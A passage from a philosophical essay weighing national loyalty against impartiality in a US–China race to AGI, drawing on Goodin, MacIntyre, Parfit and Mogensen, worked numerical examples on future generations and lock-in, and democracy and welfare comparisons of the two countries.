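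Ida could object that the organ comparison is too harsh, because an accident would be a side effect of the race and not a means of winning it. She could add that we let parents impose small risks on strangers, for example by driving their children to school. But we let people drive other people's children to school too. The driving is acceptable because the risk is tiny and nearly everyone benefits from being free to drive.

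A farmer in Peru has no part in the race. If the race improves her prospects overall, perhaps because it prevents something worse, then anyone can support it for that reason and Ida doesn't need to appeal to partiality. If it worsens the farmer's prospects, Ida is helping to endanger her for the sake of Ida's compatriots, which is what partiality does least to justify. Self-defence doesn't change this much, because a country may defend itself against a rival that threatens it, but the farmer isn't threatening anyone.

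### Where the division of labour breaks down

A government might say that it is only doing its job when it favors its own citizens. On Goodin's account, everyone has duties to everyone, and states divide the work by each looking after its own citizens. This arrangement makes sense as long as one state's work doesn't prevent the others from doing theirs.

Goodin's examples from law show that a state has less freedom to impose harm abroad than at home. A government may allow a factory's fumes to damage its own citizens' property, but not property in another country. It may dam a river wholly within its territory even if citizens downstream lose water, but it may not dam an international river if foreigners downstream would lose water. American law capped the liability of civilian nuclear reactor operators at $560 million. Goodin says that if the Fermi reactor in Detroit had melted down and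 polluted Canada, the cap would not have been valid under international law as a limit on what Canadians could recover.

Goodin admits that law is only a rough guide to morality, but it seems right here. People in Detroit may have got cheaper electricity in return for the risk, and they could vote against the politicians who allowed it. Canadians across the river may have had neither advantage.

AGI could harm people in every country. The Kenyan government is responsible for protecting Kenyans, but it can't inspect a laboratory in California or Beijing, and it may be unable to refuse the demands of whichever state ends up controlling AGI. With respect to this risk, most of the world's people are like the refugees in Goodin's account, who have no state to protect them and so are the responsibility of all states together. Goodin compares governments to lawyers, who may press their clients'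 cases as hard as they can only if everyone has a lawyer.

The government's duty to protect its citizens includes protecting them from the rival's AGI, which gives it a reason to act. But that duty is only its share of a duty to everyone, so it can't justify endangering people elsewhere. In the same way, a lifeguard responsible for one swimmer may not reach him by driving a speedboat through the other bathers. Goodin concludes that in the world as it is, putting compatriots' claims first is often, and perhaps usually, wrong. He was thinking largely of refugees and of states without the resources to care for their people, but his conclusion is even stronger for a risk that a rich, well-run state can't keep out.

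### Loyalty against mankind

A patriot who accepts all this might reply that loyalty sometimes requires her to support her country anyway. MacIntyre concedes that loyalty may require her to support a national enterprise even against mankind's best interests, if it is crucial to the nation's project and perhaps to its survival. He says claims about mankind's best interests are usually disputable and at worst "cloudy rhetoric", but he thinks the overthrow of Nazi Germany clearly served them. He adds that what serves mankind is generally much clearer in retrospect.

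If MacIntyre is right, a patriot can't use her loyalty as evidence that her country's success would be good for the world, because she would have to be loyal even in some cases where that success would be bad. He is also wary of people who treat their country's cause as humanity's. Robespierre proclaimed that the cause of France and the cause of the Rights of Man were the same, and nineteenth-century Americans made a similar claim for the United States in Fourth of July speeches. Someone who believes this never has to find out whether she would put her country or humanity first.

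MacIntyre gives the patriot two ways to resist a bad national enterprise. She can appeal to her country's own standards. For example, the Iron Cross was Germany's recognition of devotion to Germany, so the Nazis had to repudiate a German standard to persecute Jewish veterans who had won it. Or she can accept a universal moral law that limits her loyalty, as Christian patriots do. An American could use either to oppose a reckless race. But a country's own standards may not condemn the enterprise, and MacIntyre grants that patriotism remains morally dangerous even when a universal law limits it.

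The danger of partiality depends on what might go wrong. If the race could kill everyone, including the patriot's compatriots, her loyalty gives her a reason to oppose recklessness. She and the impartial person are more likely to disagree if success would be safe for her country but give it control over everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that when MacIntyre's patriot treats certain large interests of his country as beyond criticism, his concern for it becomes exclusive and most likely aggressive.

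### How partiality can defeat itself

The objections to partiality so far concern its effects on outsiders, but Derek Parfit found a problem that arises even for people who care only about how their own side does. In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979), he proposes that a moral theory is self-defeating if we believe we ought to do what will cause our moral aims to be achieved less well.

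Suppose two countries of equal size can each race to AGI or hold back. The numbers below are invented and show how well each country's people fare; higher is better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A's government believes that it should put its own people first. If B holds back, racing gives A's people 4 instead of 3. If B races, racing gives them 2 instead of 1. So A races whatever it expects B to do, and B's government reasons the same way. Because both governments put their own people first, both peoples end up with 2, when they would have had 3 if both governments had held back.

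An impartial government would add the two peoples' scores, which total 6 if both governments hold back, 5 if only one races, and 4 if both race. It would therefore hold back whatever the other government did.

In this example, mild partiality isn't enough to make A race. Suppose A's government multiplies its own people's score by *w* and adds the other people's score. If B holds back, A prefers racing when 4*w* + 1 > 3*w* + 3. If B races, A prefers racing when 2*w* + 2 > *w* + 4. Both conditions simplify to *w* > 2. A moderate patriot who counted her compatriots one and a half times as much as foreigners would hold back, but someone who counted them three times as much would race.

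In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives many cases with this structure. In one, each fisherman on a lake catches more if he doesn't limit his catch, but when none of them limits it, the stocks collapse and they can't feed their children. Parfit distinguishes political solutions from psychological ones, the most important of which are moral. For the two countries, a political solution might be a treaty with inspections and penalties large enough to make racing a bad choice. Moral solutions depend on people's motives, such as being trustworthy, not wanting to free-ride on others' restraint, or caring enough about everyone affected.

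Parfit also has an answer to the engineer who thinks her own part in a race is too small to matter. He imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that adds an imperceptible amount to the pain of each of a thousand victims. Together they cause severe pain. Parfit says a person should ask both whether her act will harm other people and whether it belongs to a set of acts that together will harm them.

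Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, disagrees strongly with Parfit's claim that common-sense morality fails in its own terms. One way to resist the claim is to point out that common-sense morality requires people to keep promises and treat others fairly, as well as to do the best they can for their own. Governments that followed these rules might make an agreement and stick to it. This reply seems right, but it saves common-sense morality by limiting national partiality, so it doesn't help someone who thinks that loyalty justifies racing.

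Supporters of racing would do better to dispute the numbers. Suppose that if only one country raced, the other's people would end up with −5 instead of 1, because the winner would dominate them. If B races, an impartial government in A would then race too, since the total would be 4 instead of −1. But it would hold back if it expected B to hold back, since the total would be 6 instead of −1. Two impartial governments would therefore race only if they didn't trust each other to hold back. So if losing would be a disaster, it can be right to race against a rival that is certain to race, but it also becomes more important to find out whether the rival could be persuaded to stop.

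Impartial aims don't guarantee a good result either. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books notes that the outcome may be far worse if everyone does all that consequentialism seems to require than if everyone does less. Suppose Americans and Chinese each sincerely judge that the world needs their own country to win. Both will race, just as they would have out of loyalty. People whose loyalty has shaped their judgment can therefore end up in the bottom right corner of the table while believing they are impartial.

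### What an effective altruist can say

An effective altruist has three main options. She can give her country no extra weight, give it extra weight only in her private life, or give it a small extra weight that breaks ties.

Giving national loyalty no weight is the simplest option, and the only one that fits the question of whose victory would be best for humanity. It would be too strict as a rule for a whole life, though, and effective altruism doesn't forbid someone to fulfill an obligation to the community that educated her.

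If she gives her country extra weight only in private life, she can support her local hospital, teach her children her country's songs and hope that it wins the World Cup. She sets this loyalty aside when she judges who should build AGI or decides whether to help. McMahan wants something similar for whole societies. He would keep national life in the private sphere as far as possible, organise politics around shared political ideals, and give some power to bodies above the state, such as the European Union, and some to bodies below it. He expects that people would then be less willing to die for their groups, but also less willing to kill for them. He admits that national unity often supports political unity and that he has no compelling answer to this objection.

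Ida may favour her country with her own time and money, but not by putting other people at risk. Asking who bears the burden is a better test than asking whether her conduct is private, because it isn't always obvious what counts as private. Her job is part of her private life in one sense, but her work may affect people on every continent.

The tie-breaking option is modest in one way, because a small national weight rarely changes the answer for a technology that affects everyone. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's people. Suppose that each of them would be 10 units better off after an American victory than after a Chinese one. If everyone counts equally, losses to the rest of the world outweigh this gain once they exceed about 0.42 units per person. If Americans count for 10 per cent more than others, that threshold rises only to about 0.46.

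But nobody can measure these quantities so finely. If "tie" means only that the evidence is unclear, most hard questions about AGI are ties, and a weight that was supposed to be small will decide them. Chinese effective altruists who used the same rule would break the same ties the other way, and both groups would have a reason to race. So when the evidence is unclear, an effective altruist should say that she doesn't know whose victory would be better. She may still prefer to work for her own country if the work puts nobody else at risk, but she should describe that as a preference, not a finding about what is good for humanity.

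## How future people change the weight of national loyalty

Americans are about 4 per cent of the people alive, but if AGI lets one government settle how people live for centuries, almost everyone affected will be born later. About 130 million babies are born each year. At that rate, more people will be born in the next 65 years than are alive now, and more than 100 billion will be born in the next 800 years.

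Longtermists conclude from numbers like these that improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do now. They assume that future people matter as much as present people, that there may be a great many of them, and that we can tell which of our actions will make their lives better. The last assumption is usually the hardest to defend, because the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to trace. Lock-in would be an exception, since its effects last by definition.

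Impartiality across time means giving future people the same weight as people alive now. In *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, Mogensen quotes the philosopher Simon Caney, who argues that a person's place in time doesn't make her less deserving or her needs less pressing. Most moral philosophers agree, including critics of utilitarianism such as John Rawls.

Economists discount future benefits partly for a reason that is compatible with giving future people equal weight. They often write the discount rate as *r* = *δ* + *ηg*, where *g* is the growth rate of consumption and *η* reflects how much less an extra dollar matters to people as they get richer. A dollar in 2100 can count for less because its owner will probably be richer than people today. Only *δ*, the rate of pure time preference, gives less weight to people's well-being because it comes later. The economist William Nordhaus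 sets *δ* at 1.5 per cent a year. Nicholas Stern sets it at 0.1 per cent, and only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. Someone living 500 years from now counts for about 1/1,710 as much as someone alive today at Nordhaus's rate, and about three-fifths as much at Stern's.

### Do national ties reach future people?

A patriot can accept that future people matter and add that some of them will belong to her own nation. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician, described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Thompson, in *Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity*, describes a nation as a political society that lasts through many generations. Its citizens honour their dead, try to right old wrongs and make sacrifices for posterity, and their government makes agreements that later generations are supposed to keep. *The Community,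 the Nation, and Obligations to Future Generations* calls a similar outlook "thinking like a nation". In a passage that *Inherited Obligations and Generational Continuity* (1999) quotes, Miller says that because our forebears toiled and bled for the nation, we inherit an obligation to continue their work.

Our lives will not overlap with those of people living three centuries from now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes that generations who never overlap can't cooperate or exchange anything directly. This poses a difficulty for anyone who bases national partiality on fair play, because those future compatriots have contributed nothing to us.

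In *Why Posterity Matters*, De-Shalit replies that people already behave as members of communities that outlast them. They baptise their children, open parliaments with old ceremonies and mourn soldiers who died before they were born. He admits that these customs may only show how people feel. The customs also mostly concern the past, and a dead soldier may have done something for the person who mourns him.

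De-Shalit doesn't think the community he describes extends forever. He expects people to listen if told to share coal with those who will live six or twelve generations from now, but to laugh if told to share it with people in the year 3993. He says our duties to provide for future people "fade away" as those people become more remote. We still have a strong duty not to harm them, but he says this duty doesn't come from community, and he compares it to what many Westerners feel they owe starving people in Somalia. On his view, then, Americans and Chinese of the remote future have the same claim on an American today.

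McMahan's duty of gratitude to the nation could last longer, because people repay it by passing on the nation's institutions, values and treasures. But an American can pass on the Constitution, jazz and the national parks without her country controlling anyone else's future. McMahan adds that someone whose national culture is deficient may have a duty to improve it by borrowing from other cultures, which requires those cultures to survive. So the duty gives an American good reason to resist domination by a rival, but little reason to help her own country dominate.

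The nation may not last either. A loyal British subject in Boston in 1740 would have counted the people of Yorkshire as her compatriots, and expected their descendants and hers to be compatriots too. Some of her great-grandchildren may have fought theirs in the War of 1812. More recently, the two Germanies merged, Czechoslovakia split and the Soviet Union broke up. Families also move between countries. If a woman has two children and each of her descendants has two more, she will have about a thousand descendants in the tenth generation, some of whom will probably be citizens of other countries.

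Our actions now also affect who our future compatriots will be. A country that won control through AGI might annex its neighbours or attract a billion immigrants. These people would be compatriots only because of the victory, though a patriot could cite the benefit to them as a reason to want it. Similarly, a couple deciding which of two orphans to adopt can't choose one on the grounds that he would become their son, because the other would too if they adopted him.

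A national tie can plausibly extend to the children and grandchildren of people who now share a country's institutions. The tie weakens in later generations, and it becomes harder to say whom it would favour.

### Mogensen's case for putting nearer generations first

If national loyalty doesn't extend to people in the far future, a patriot might try to give the far future less weight. Mogensen argues that some discounting of later generations is justifiable. His reason is agent-relative, so it doesn't imply that later generations have lower moral status. People may care most about the next generation because it consists of their children, and somewhat less about each later generation as the family tie weakens. He calls this "discounting for kinship".

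Parfit objected that kinship can't justify the standard discount rate, partly because he thought special ties make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen replies with the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless you divert it toward one. Your reasons against diverting it would be much stronger if that one person were your own child. This seems right, but it shows only that we have extra reason not to harm our own, whereas a patriot would need to show that we have less reason than usual not to harm strangers.

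Mogensen also argues that any large policy changes which people come to exist. A few centuries from now, everyone alive may be someone who would not have existed under a different policy, so on some views the policy can't have harmed them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Mogensen concludes that it is hard to place special emphasis on "inflicting harm" in such cases, not that those people's suffering is unimportant.

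Parfit's other objection was that *δ* would have to fall toward zero over time, because kinship only adds to the concern we owe everyone. Once that extra concern has worn off, a remote descendant should still count as much as a living stranger. Mogensen accepts this. A falling rate means later generations will sometimes want to reverse their ancestors' plans, but he doesn't think this makes anyone inconsistent, since the later generations are different people with different children.

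The comparison with strangers limits how steep the discount can be. If people weighted their descendants 500 years from now at 1/1,710, they would also have to value one of themselves above 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen thinks this is too much "clan loyalty" and suggests the weight should never drop below 1/500. If every future person counted for 1/500, it would still take more than 4 trillion of them to outweigh everyone alive today. But a large enough future population could do so, and Mogensen admits present people may therefore have to make very great sacrifices.

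Discounting for kinship also applies only to a person's own descendants. It gives an American no reason to count an unrelated stranger in 2300 for less than an unrelated stranger today. And because people have different descendants, it provides no single discount rate for everyone to use.

Mogensen tries to remove these two limits by taking the point of view of everyone now alive. He imagines that Hiroko's son and Nadezhda's daughter are drowning, along with a stranger to both women. The women can save exactly two people, and only by working together. Neither has a special reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save the two children. Similarly, when humanity acts together on climate change or the risks of AI, it may have a shared reason to put the next generation first, because that generation is humanity's children. Mogensen leaves open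 what this "world community" is and how its reasons affect what individuals should do.

The patriot gains little by speaking either as an American or for humanity. As an American, she may favour her own descendants, but future foreigners count as much as present ones. She may discount later generations if she speaks for humanity, but no one is a foreigner from that point of view, so Americans get no extra weight.

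In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) argues that nearness in time strengthens some duties, even between strangers. He imagines someone in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many people he has asked would save the 5,000.

He also draws on a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, in which the median respondent said that a programme would have to save 324 lives a hundred years from now to be as good as one that saved 100 lives this year. The survey is weak evidence for discounting, however, because 64 per cent of respondents said that a death from pollution in a hundred years would be as bad as one next year. Frederick also worried that his question about the two programmes might have suggested to people that they should discount, and that they might have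 doubted whether the later lives would really be saved.

Lloyd also limits how much he discounts future people, since he thinks we should never save one person today rather than a billion people at any later date. His discount applies equally to Americans and Chinese of the same generation.

### A worked example

Suppose that a country has 0.34 billion people, about as many as the United States, and that 7.9 billion people live elsewhere. If the country wins a race to AGI, each compatriot gains 10 units of well-being and nobody else gains anything. If the countries develop AGI in a shared project, everyone gains 1 unit. If *w* is again the weight of a compatriot's gain relative to a foreigner's, a patriot prefers victory, in billions of units, when

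3.4*w* > 0.34*w* + 7.9

which means that *w* must be more than about 2.6.

If there are also 100 billion future people, none of them compatriots, who would each gain 1 unit from the shared project and nothing from victory, the right-hand side grows by 100 and *w* must be more than about 35. If instead 4 per cent of those future people are compatriots, who would each gain 10 units from victory and 1 from the shared project, the condition becomes 43.4*w* > 4.34*w* + 103.9, and the threshold falls back to about 2.7.

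| People included | Weight above which victory wins |
|---|---|
| Only those alive now | 2.6 |
| 100 billion future people as well, none of them compatriots | 35 |
| 100 billion future people as well, 4% of them compatriots with the same extra weight | 2.7 |
| 100 billion future people as well, 4% of them compatriots with no extra weight | 22 |

The threshold falls back because compatriots make up about 4 per cent of the present population too. Adding more people in the same proportions enlarges both sides of the comparison without changing which is larger. So the size of the future alone doesn't defeat national loyalty. The result depends on how many future people are compatriots, how much they would gain, and whether loyalty extends to them. If loyalty doesn't extend to future compatriots, they count like anyone else, and the patriot has to give her living compatriots about 22 times the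 weight of other people.

Giving less weight to people further in the future would lower some of these numbers. If we gave all future people the weight implied by Frederick's median answer, about 0.31, the threshold of 35 would fall to about 13, which is still far more than a moderate patriot could defend.

The example assumes the same people will exist whichever project goes ahead. This is almost certainly false, so a real comparison would also need a theory of population ethics. The example also assumes that gains can be added up and that a unit of gain is worth the same to everyone, so it ignores any priority for the worse-off. It treats the gains as certain and the shared project as a real option, and it leaves out the risk of disaster with either project.

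It also assumes that victory does not harm foreigners. If victory took 1 unit from each of the 7.9 billion living foreigners, the threshold with no future people would double to about 5.2. The patriot would then also be causing harm, which partiality does little to justify.

### Why lock-in makes the winner matter more

Counting future people can weaken the case for favouring one's own country while making it matter more which country wins. Suppose people would be 0.1 units better off on average under one winner than under the other. For the 8.24 billion people alive now, the total difference is about 0.8 billion units. If the winner's influence lasts long enough to affect another 100 billion people equally, the total is about 10.8 billion, or thirteen times as much. Even if there is only a one in ten chance of such lock-in, and the influence otherwise ends with the people now alive, the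 expected difference is about 1.8 billion, more than double the figure for present people alone.

The calculation gives nobody extra weight, so a Peruvian farmer has the same reason to care about the winner as an American engineer does. It doesn't determine which country either of them should prefer.

Lock-in also prevents people from correcting mistakes. Bad governments usually end because their rulers die, voters remove them, subjects rebel or rivals defeat them. The Soviet Union, for example, lasted less than seventy years. A government that used AGI to protect itself from all these threats might last indefinitely.

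Even a fairly good government could do great damage by making its values permanent. In 1750, most of the great powers permitted slavery or serfdom. If one of them had been able to make its laws permanent, it would have been important for it to be the best of them, but it would have been better still if none could. Someone who cares about future people should therefore ask both whether a winning country's present values are good and whether it would leave future people able to change course.

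Defenders of national communities have reason to ask this too. De-Shalit holds that members of a community spanning generations must be free to question its values, and to change them or leave. McMahan mentions that a variety of cultures gives dissidents somewhere to go and lets each culture learn from the others. A single permanent victor could take away that freedom, the refuge for dissidents, and the chance to learn from other cultures.

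Loyalty can nevertheless make lock-in tempting. Lloyd imagines a man who sets up a charitable foundation while married to an archaeologist. An oracle has told him that she will die in a few decades and that he will then marry a cancer researcher. For his present wife's sake, he has some reason to write a charter that forces the foundation to support her museum forever, even though he will later have reason to spend the money on cancer research. A patriot who could make her country's supremacy permanent has a similar reason to do so. But she would be restricting billions of people who had no say and will have loyalties of their own, whereas the man is restricting what he may do with his own money.

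### Does present persecution still count?

Some effective altruists have argued that because so many people may live in the future, a government's persecution of minorities, though terrible, should have little effect on how we judge a future under its control. If a government persecutes 10 million people now and 100 billion people will live later, the number of victims is equal to only 0.01 per cent of the future population. With trillions of future people, the percentage would be even smaller.

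The present victims do make up that small a share of the total, but how a government treats people now is also evidence of how it will treat people later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning of the persecution raises from 10 to 20 per cent the chance that the government will one day mistreat 5 billion of those 100 billion people. That adds 500 million expected future victims, fifty times the number of present ones, and the evidence would matter even more if the future population were larger.

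People can disagree about how well a government's present conduct predicts what it would do with AGI. Rulers often repress people because they fear losing power, and AGI might make them secure enough to relax. But authoritarian governments have seldom loosened their control just because they were firmly in power, and rulers who can't be removed lose one of their main reasons to treat people well. Some governments also persecute people because they despise them, and that contempt would not end once the government was secure.

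A government would normally change so much over many centuries that its present conduct would be weak evidence of how it would govern later. But if we expect lock-in soon, the people who make their rule permanent would be today's rulers or their near successors, so their present conduct is some of the best evidence we have.

Another version of the argument is that a persecuting government may have few future victims, because it will have assimilated its minorities by force or left them out when it settled new places. But then there would be few victims because the persecution had succeeded. A government that has eliminated one group this way has shown what it may do to the next group it finds inconvenient, including groups that don't exist yet.

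## Comparing what the United States and China would do with advanced AI

Someone who looks at the two countries first and picks her criteria afterwards can nearly always find some that her favourite meets. If she admires China's record against poverty, she'll decide that living standards matter most, and if she admires the American Constitution, she'll decide that liberty does. So it's better to write the criteria down before looking at the countries. These six cover most of what people in the debate argue about:

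- **Ordinary welfare:** how well would most people live under the winner's influence?
- **Freedom to dissent and revise values:** could people criticise their rulers and change their society's course?
- **Treatment of outsiders:** what would the winner do to peoples who can't resist it?
- **Spread of power:** how many people would have a say, and could anyone stop a bad ruler?
- **Care over losing control:** how likely are the developers to build AI that escapes human control?
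- **Sharing of gains:** who would get the wealth, the medicines and the AI systems themselves?

People anywhere could accept this list, though they would weight its criteria differently. OscarD, for example, judges mainly by welfare and grants that anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake should think considerably worse of a Chinese-led future than he does. The criteria also affect one another. During the Great Leap Forward of 1958–62, Chinese officials who were afraid to report bad news exaggerated harvests, and tens of millions of people starved.

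Losing control differs from the other five, which concern what people would do with AI that obeys them. If the developers lose control, no government can use the AI as it wants, and it hardly matters whose laboratory built it. So we need to ask how likely each country is to keep control and, separately, what the people in control would do, which depends on who they are.

### Who would hold the power

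In China, one man would probably decide what to do with advanced AI. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) describes Xi Jinping as having consolidated personal power to a degree not seen in China for decades. He began a third term as the party's general secretary in 2022, although his recent predecessors had kept to two, and he also heads the state and the armed forces. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission that runs the military, along with eight other generals. A leader who can remove nine generals could presumably take over an AI company. But Xi is 73, so a successor nobody can yet name might be in charge when AGI arrives.

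In the United States, private firms build the most advanced systems. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* admires the politics of some of their leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI has long supported a universal basic income, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic hopes that AI will prevent most illness and help poor countries develop. The commenter admits that these views may be posturing by billionaires.

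It may also matter less than they expect. If private companies had been about to build the first atomic bomb, the government would hardly have left them in charge of it. The government could likewise take control of AGI, and the president would then make the decisions. Amodei doesn't think Americans are safe by default. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he worries most about the CCP using AI to seize power, but he also lists democracies and AI companies as actors that might do so.

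Democracy ratings are one way to estimate how far anyone could restrain an American president. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, asks scholars and country experts to rate each country. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) ranks the United States 51st and China 171st out of 179 countries. Freedom House rates political rights and civil liberties out of 100. The earlier American scores below come from Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy*.

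| | US, 2015 | US, 2024 | US, 2025 | China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 90 | 84 | 81 | 9 |

The United States still scores far higher than China on democracy, but its score is falling quickly. Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, and they put its score back at the 1965 level. Congress's ability to constrain the president declined the most, with its score falling by a third in a single year. Elections stayed about as free and fair as before.

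In a commentary in the same volume, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators agree that the American fall was the largest in one year in the country's history, but they object to the main authors' "inflated language". They also point out that the boundaries between categories such as "liberal democracy" and "electoral democracy" are arbitrary, and that people tend to read too much into current trends. In January 2025 the Center for Systemic Peace, which runs another rating, took a gloomier view, saying that the United States was no longer a democracy and was on the cusp of autocracy.

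If the United States' V-Dem score fell by as much in each of the next three years as it did in 2025, it would end up at 0.03, slightly below China's current score. This is not a forecast, since one bad year is a poor basis for extrapolation. But someone who prefers an American victory because America is a democracy is assuming that it will still be one when AGI arrives, and its 2015 score is not enough to support that assumption.

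AGI could also weaken the checks that these ratings measure. Courts and legislatures can restrain a president partly because soldiers, police and officials may refuse to carry out illegal orders. A president whose AI systems did these jobs and obeyed only him or her would not face such refusals. When a commenter asked whether America would stay a liberal democracy once it had AGI, OscarD replied that a risk of losing democracy is better than already being autocratic. That seems right, and it favors the United States on how widely power would be shared. But the advantage is smaller than the ratings suggest, because in some futures where America "wins", an American president rules alone.

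Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter on the essay, thinks we should assume that power will be concentrated and then ask what the powerful would be like. He wants to know whether they would use the technology to become wiser or to get better advice, and how they prefer to work out what to do. This is a good way to compare two individuals, but there is little evidence to go on. Chinese politics is opaque, and neither the party's internal struggles nor American elections select people for their willingness to rethink their values.

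### Living standards and who gets the gains

The best evidence that China's government can improve ordinary people's welfare is the country's economic growth. In the late 1970s its income per person was a fraction of the average in sub-Saharan Africa, and since then hundreds of millions of people have escaped poverty. Critics are too dismissive when they say that the government mostly stopped doing terrible things and that growth from so low a base was easy, since Russia also reformed a planned economy and did much worse. But Taiwan and South Korea also grew very fast, first under right-wing dictatorships and then, in South Korea's case at least, under democracy. So China's record shows that its government can pursue growth competently, but not that growth required one-party communist rule.

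Commenters on OscarD's essay looked up China in the World Happiness Report, in which people rate their own lives out of ten. China scored 5.92, which placed it 68th of 147 countries, behind Taiwan (6.67) and South Korea (6.04) but ahead of Indonesia (5.62). One commenter objected that China had come first in a 2023 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, but he changed his mind after another explained that Ipsos interviewed people only online, which left out much of the poorer half of the population.

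OscarD expects average welfare in a Chinese-led future to be fairly high. Central planning failed in the twentieth century partly because planners couldn't process as much information as markets do, but superhuman AI might be able to process that much. Even if planning with AI were less efficient than a market, it would probably avoid blunders like the Great Leap Forward.

Rulers in the United States and China might stop caring about people whose work they no longer need. Today even a selfish government has reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, because it depends on their taxes. AGI could remove that reason in both countries.

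Optimists about China point out that the CCP is still officially committed to communism. It has restrained its billionaires, Xi has campaigned for "common prosperity", and in 2026 the government publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI. In the United States, the rich have received much of the growth of the past fifty years. But a commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* notes that Xi is firmly against "welfarism", his term for generous benefits that supposedly make people lazy. In recessions his government has preferred to invest in strategic industries rather than give consumers money.

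The same commenter thinks that if AGI put most Americans out of work, they would vote for redistribution, and that American politics could change very quickly. OscarD makes the related point that people who are no longer economically useful may need political power to get the state to look after them. So the argument for America depends on votes still counting, while the argument for China depends on its leaders being sincere. As long as votes count, they are the better safeguard because they don't require leaders to be kind.

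The two countries might also differ less on basic welfare than we'd expect. If AGI made the world economy a thousand times larger, a ruler could match today's entire world output by giving away 0.1% of the new total. Another commenter on OscarD's essay argues that almost anyone would be that generous, and cites experiments in which people give some of their money to strangers although nothing forces them to. But those experiments involve small sums and people who haven't spent decades competing for power. Contempt is also a bigger danger than stinginess, since a ruler who thinks that some group deserves to suffer won't help it even when helping costs little.

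For people in other countries, the main question is whether the winner would share the benefits of AI with them. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI and then offer its benefits to a growing group of countries in return for their support. A farmer in Peru would benefit substantially under this plan, but on terms set by the coalition.

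In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. It opposed forming exclusive groups to hold other countries back, and called for developing countries to have more say in how the world governs AI. It also said that states should respect one another's sovereignty and that AI should always remain under human control. Many people in poorer countries will find this more attractive than a group led by the United States. Chinese firms have also released many of their models for anyone to download and run, which already benefits people in other countries.

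But a country that is behind has self-interested reasons to favour equal access, since openness wins users and stops the leader from charging high prices. China's current behaviour is therefore limited evidence of what it would do if it were ahead. American generosity is also in doubt. According to Democracy Without Borders, Freedom House found that the United States and the European Union have turned away from aid programmes that support political rights and civil liberties abroad.

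OscarD mentions that China came last of 24 large countries in charitable giving, at 0.03 per cent of GDP against 1.44 per cent for the United States. He rightly puts little weight on this, because many Chinese people expect families or the government to do what Americans expect of charities, and private donors wouldn't control AGI anyway.

### Freedom to change course

OscarD prefers an American lead mostly because he thinks China would make less moral progress. His argument goes roughly like this:

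1. The best possible futures are probably very different from the present, so reaching them requires people to discover that some of their current values are wrong.
2. In recent centuries, most such discoveries, such as concern for the interests of women, minorities and animals, began in the West.
3. Liberal societies are better than authoritarian ones at taking strange new ideas seriously.
4. So a Chinese-led future would probably be decent, but it would miss most of the value that a better future could have.

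Several commenters doubted OscarD's claim that moral philosophy is stronger in the West. When one asked for evidence, he admitted that the claim was "vibes-based" and that he simply finds Western analytic philosophy more useful. Another pointed out that Mozi's impartial ethics came long before English utilitarianism. OscarD also favoured the West because the schools of thought he agrees with are more common there. A Confucian could say the same about China, since nearly everyone's favourite ideas are more common where they learned them.

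He thinks the West is ahead on animals, but concedes that American factory farming is awful. A commenter added that the Chinese government might adopt meat substitutes sooner than the US government, because it cares about efficiency and the subject is less politically charged in China.

His argument works better if we drop the history and keep the claim about institutions. He notes that Taiwan shares much of mainland China's cultural heritage but has become far more liberal and pluralistic. This suggests that the obstacle is the CCP's system of government rather than anything about Chinese people or their values, and an open-minded Chinese citizen could agree.

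Criticizing the government is much harder in China than in the United States. Freedom House gives China 11 points out of 60 for civil liberties and the United States 49. At least 50 journalists were in Chinese prisons in December 2025. One of them, Zhang Zhan, had already served four years for her reporting when a court sentenced her in September to another four for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". Several Chinese universities have deleted "freedom of thought" from their charters and added pledges of loyalty to the party. Freedom of expression has been declining in the United States too, and Nord and colleagues put it at its lowest level in 60 years, but Americans can still publish books calling their government's AI policy a disaster.

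Another commenter accused OscarD of treating the CCP as if it never changed. Mao's successors abandoned most of his economic policy within a few years of his death, and the party's outlook has shifted several times since. OscarD replied that rulers could use superhuman AI to lock in their values unless they deliberately chose not to. So the objection is much weaker if lock-in comes soon.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose family suffered under the CCP, gave the most upvoted reply. He pointed out that the West is also where the ideas OscarD would most abhor are common, such as the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment. He also feared that Western subcultures might break away after AGI and set up societies with vast computing power, where nobody could stop them from doing terrible things. He was "pretty torn" and said he might slightly prefer a future dominated by the CCP, though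 he thought both options were incredibly risky.

People who are free to revise their values can also change them for the worse, and Wei Dai's reply is a problem for anyone who assumes that pluralism leads to progress. Among a thousand independent communities, some will probably be far better than any government would permit and some far worse. If the worst ones can cause enormous suffering, a dull but uniform future might be preferable. The usual liberal answer is to let communities live as they like but forbid them to torture anyone, which requires somebody with the power to enforce that ban.

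#### The survey on eternal punishment

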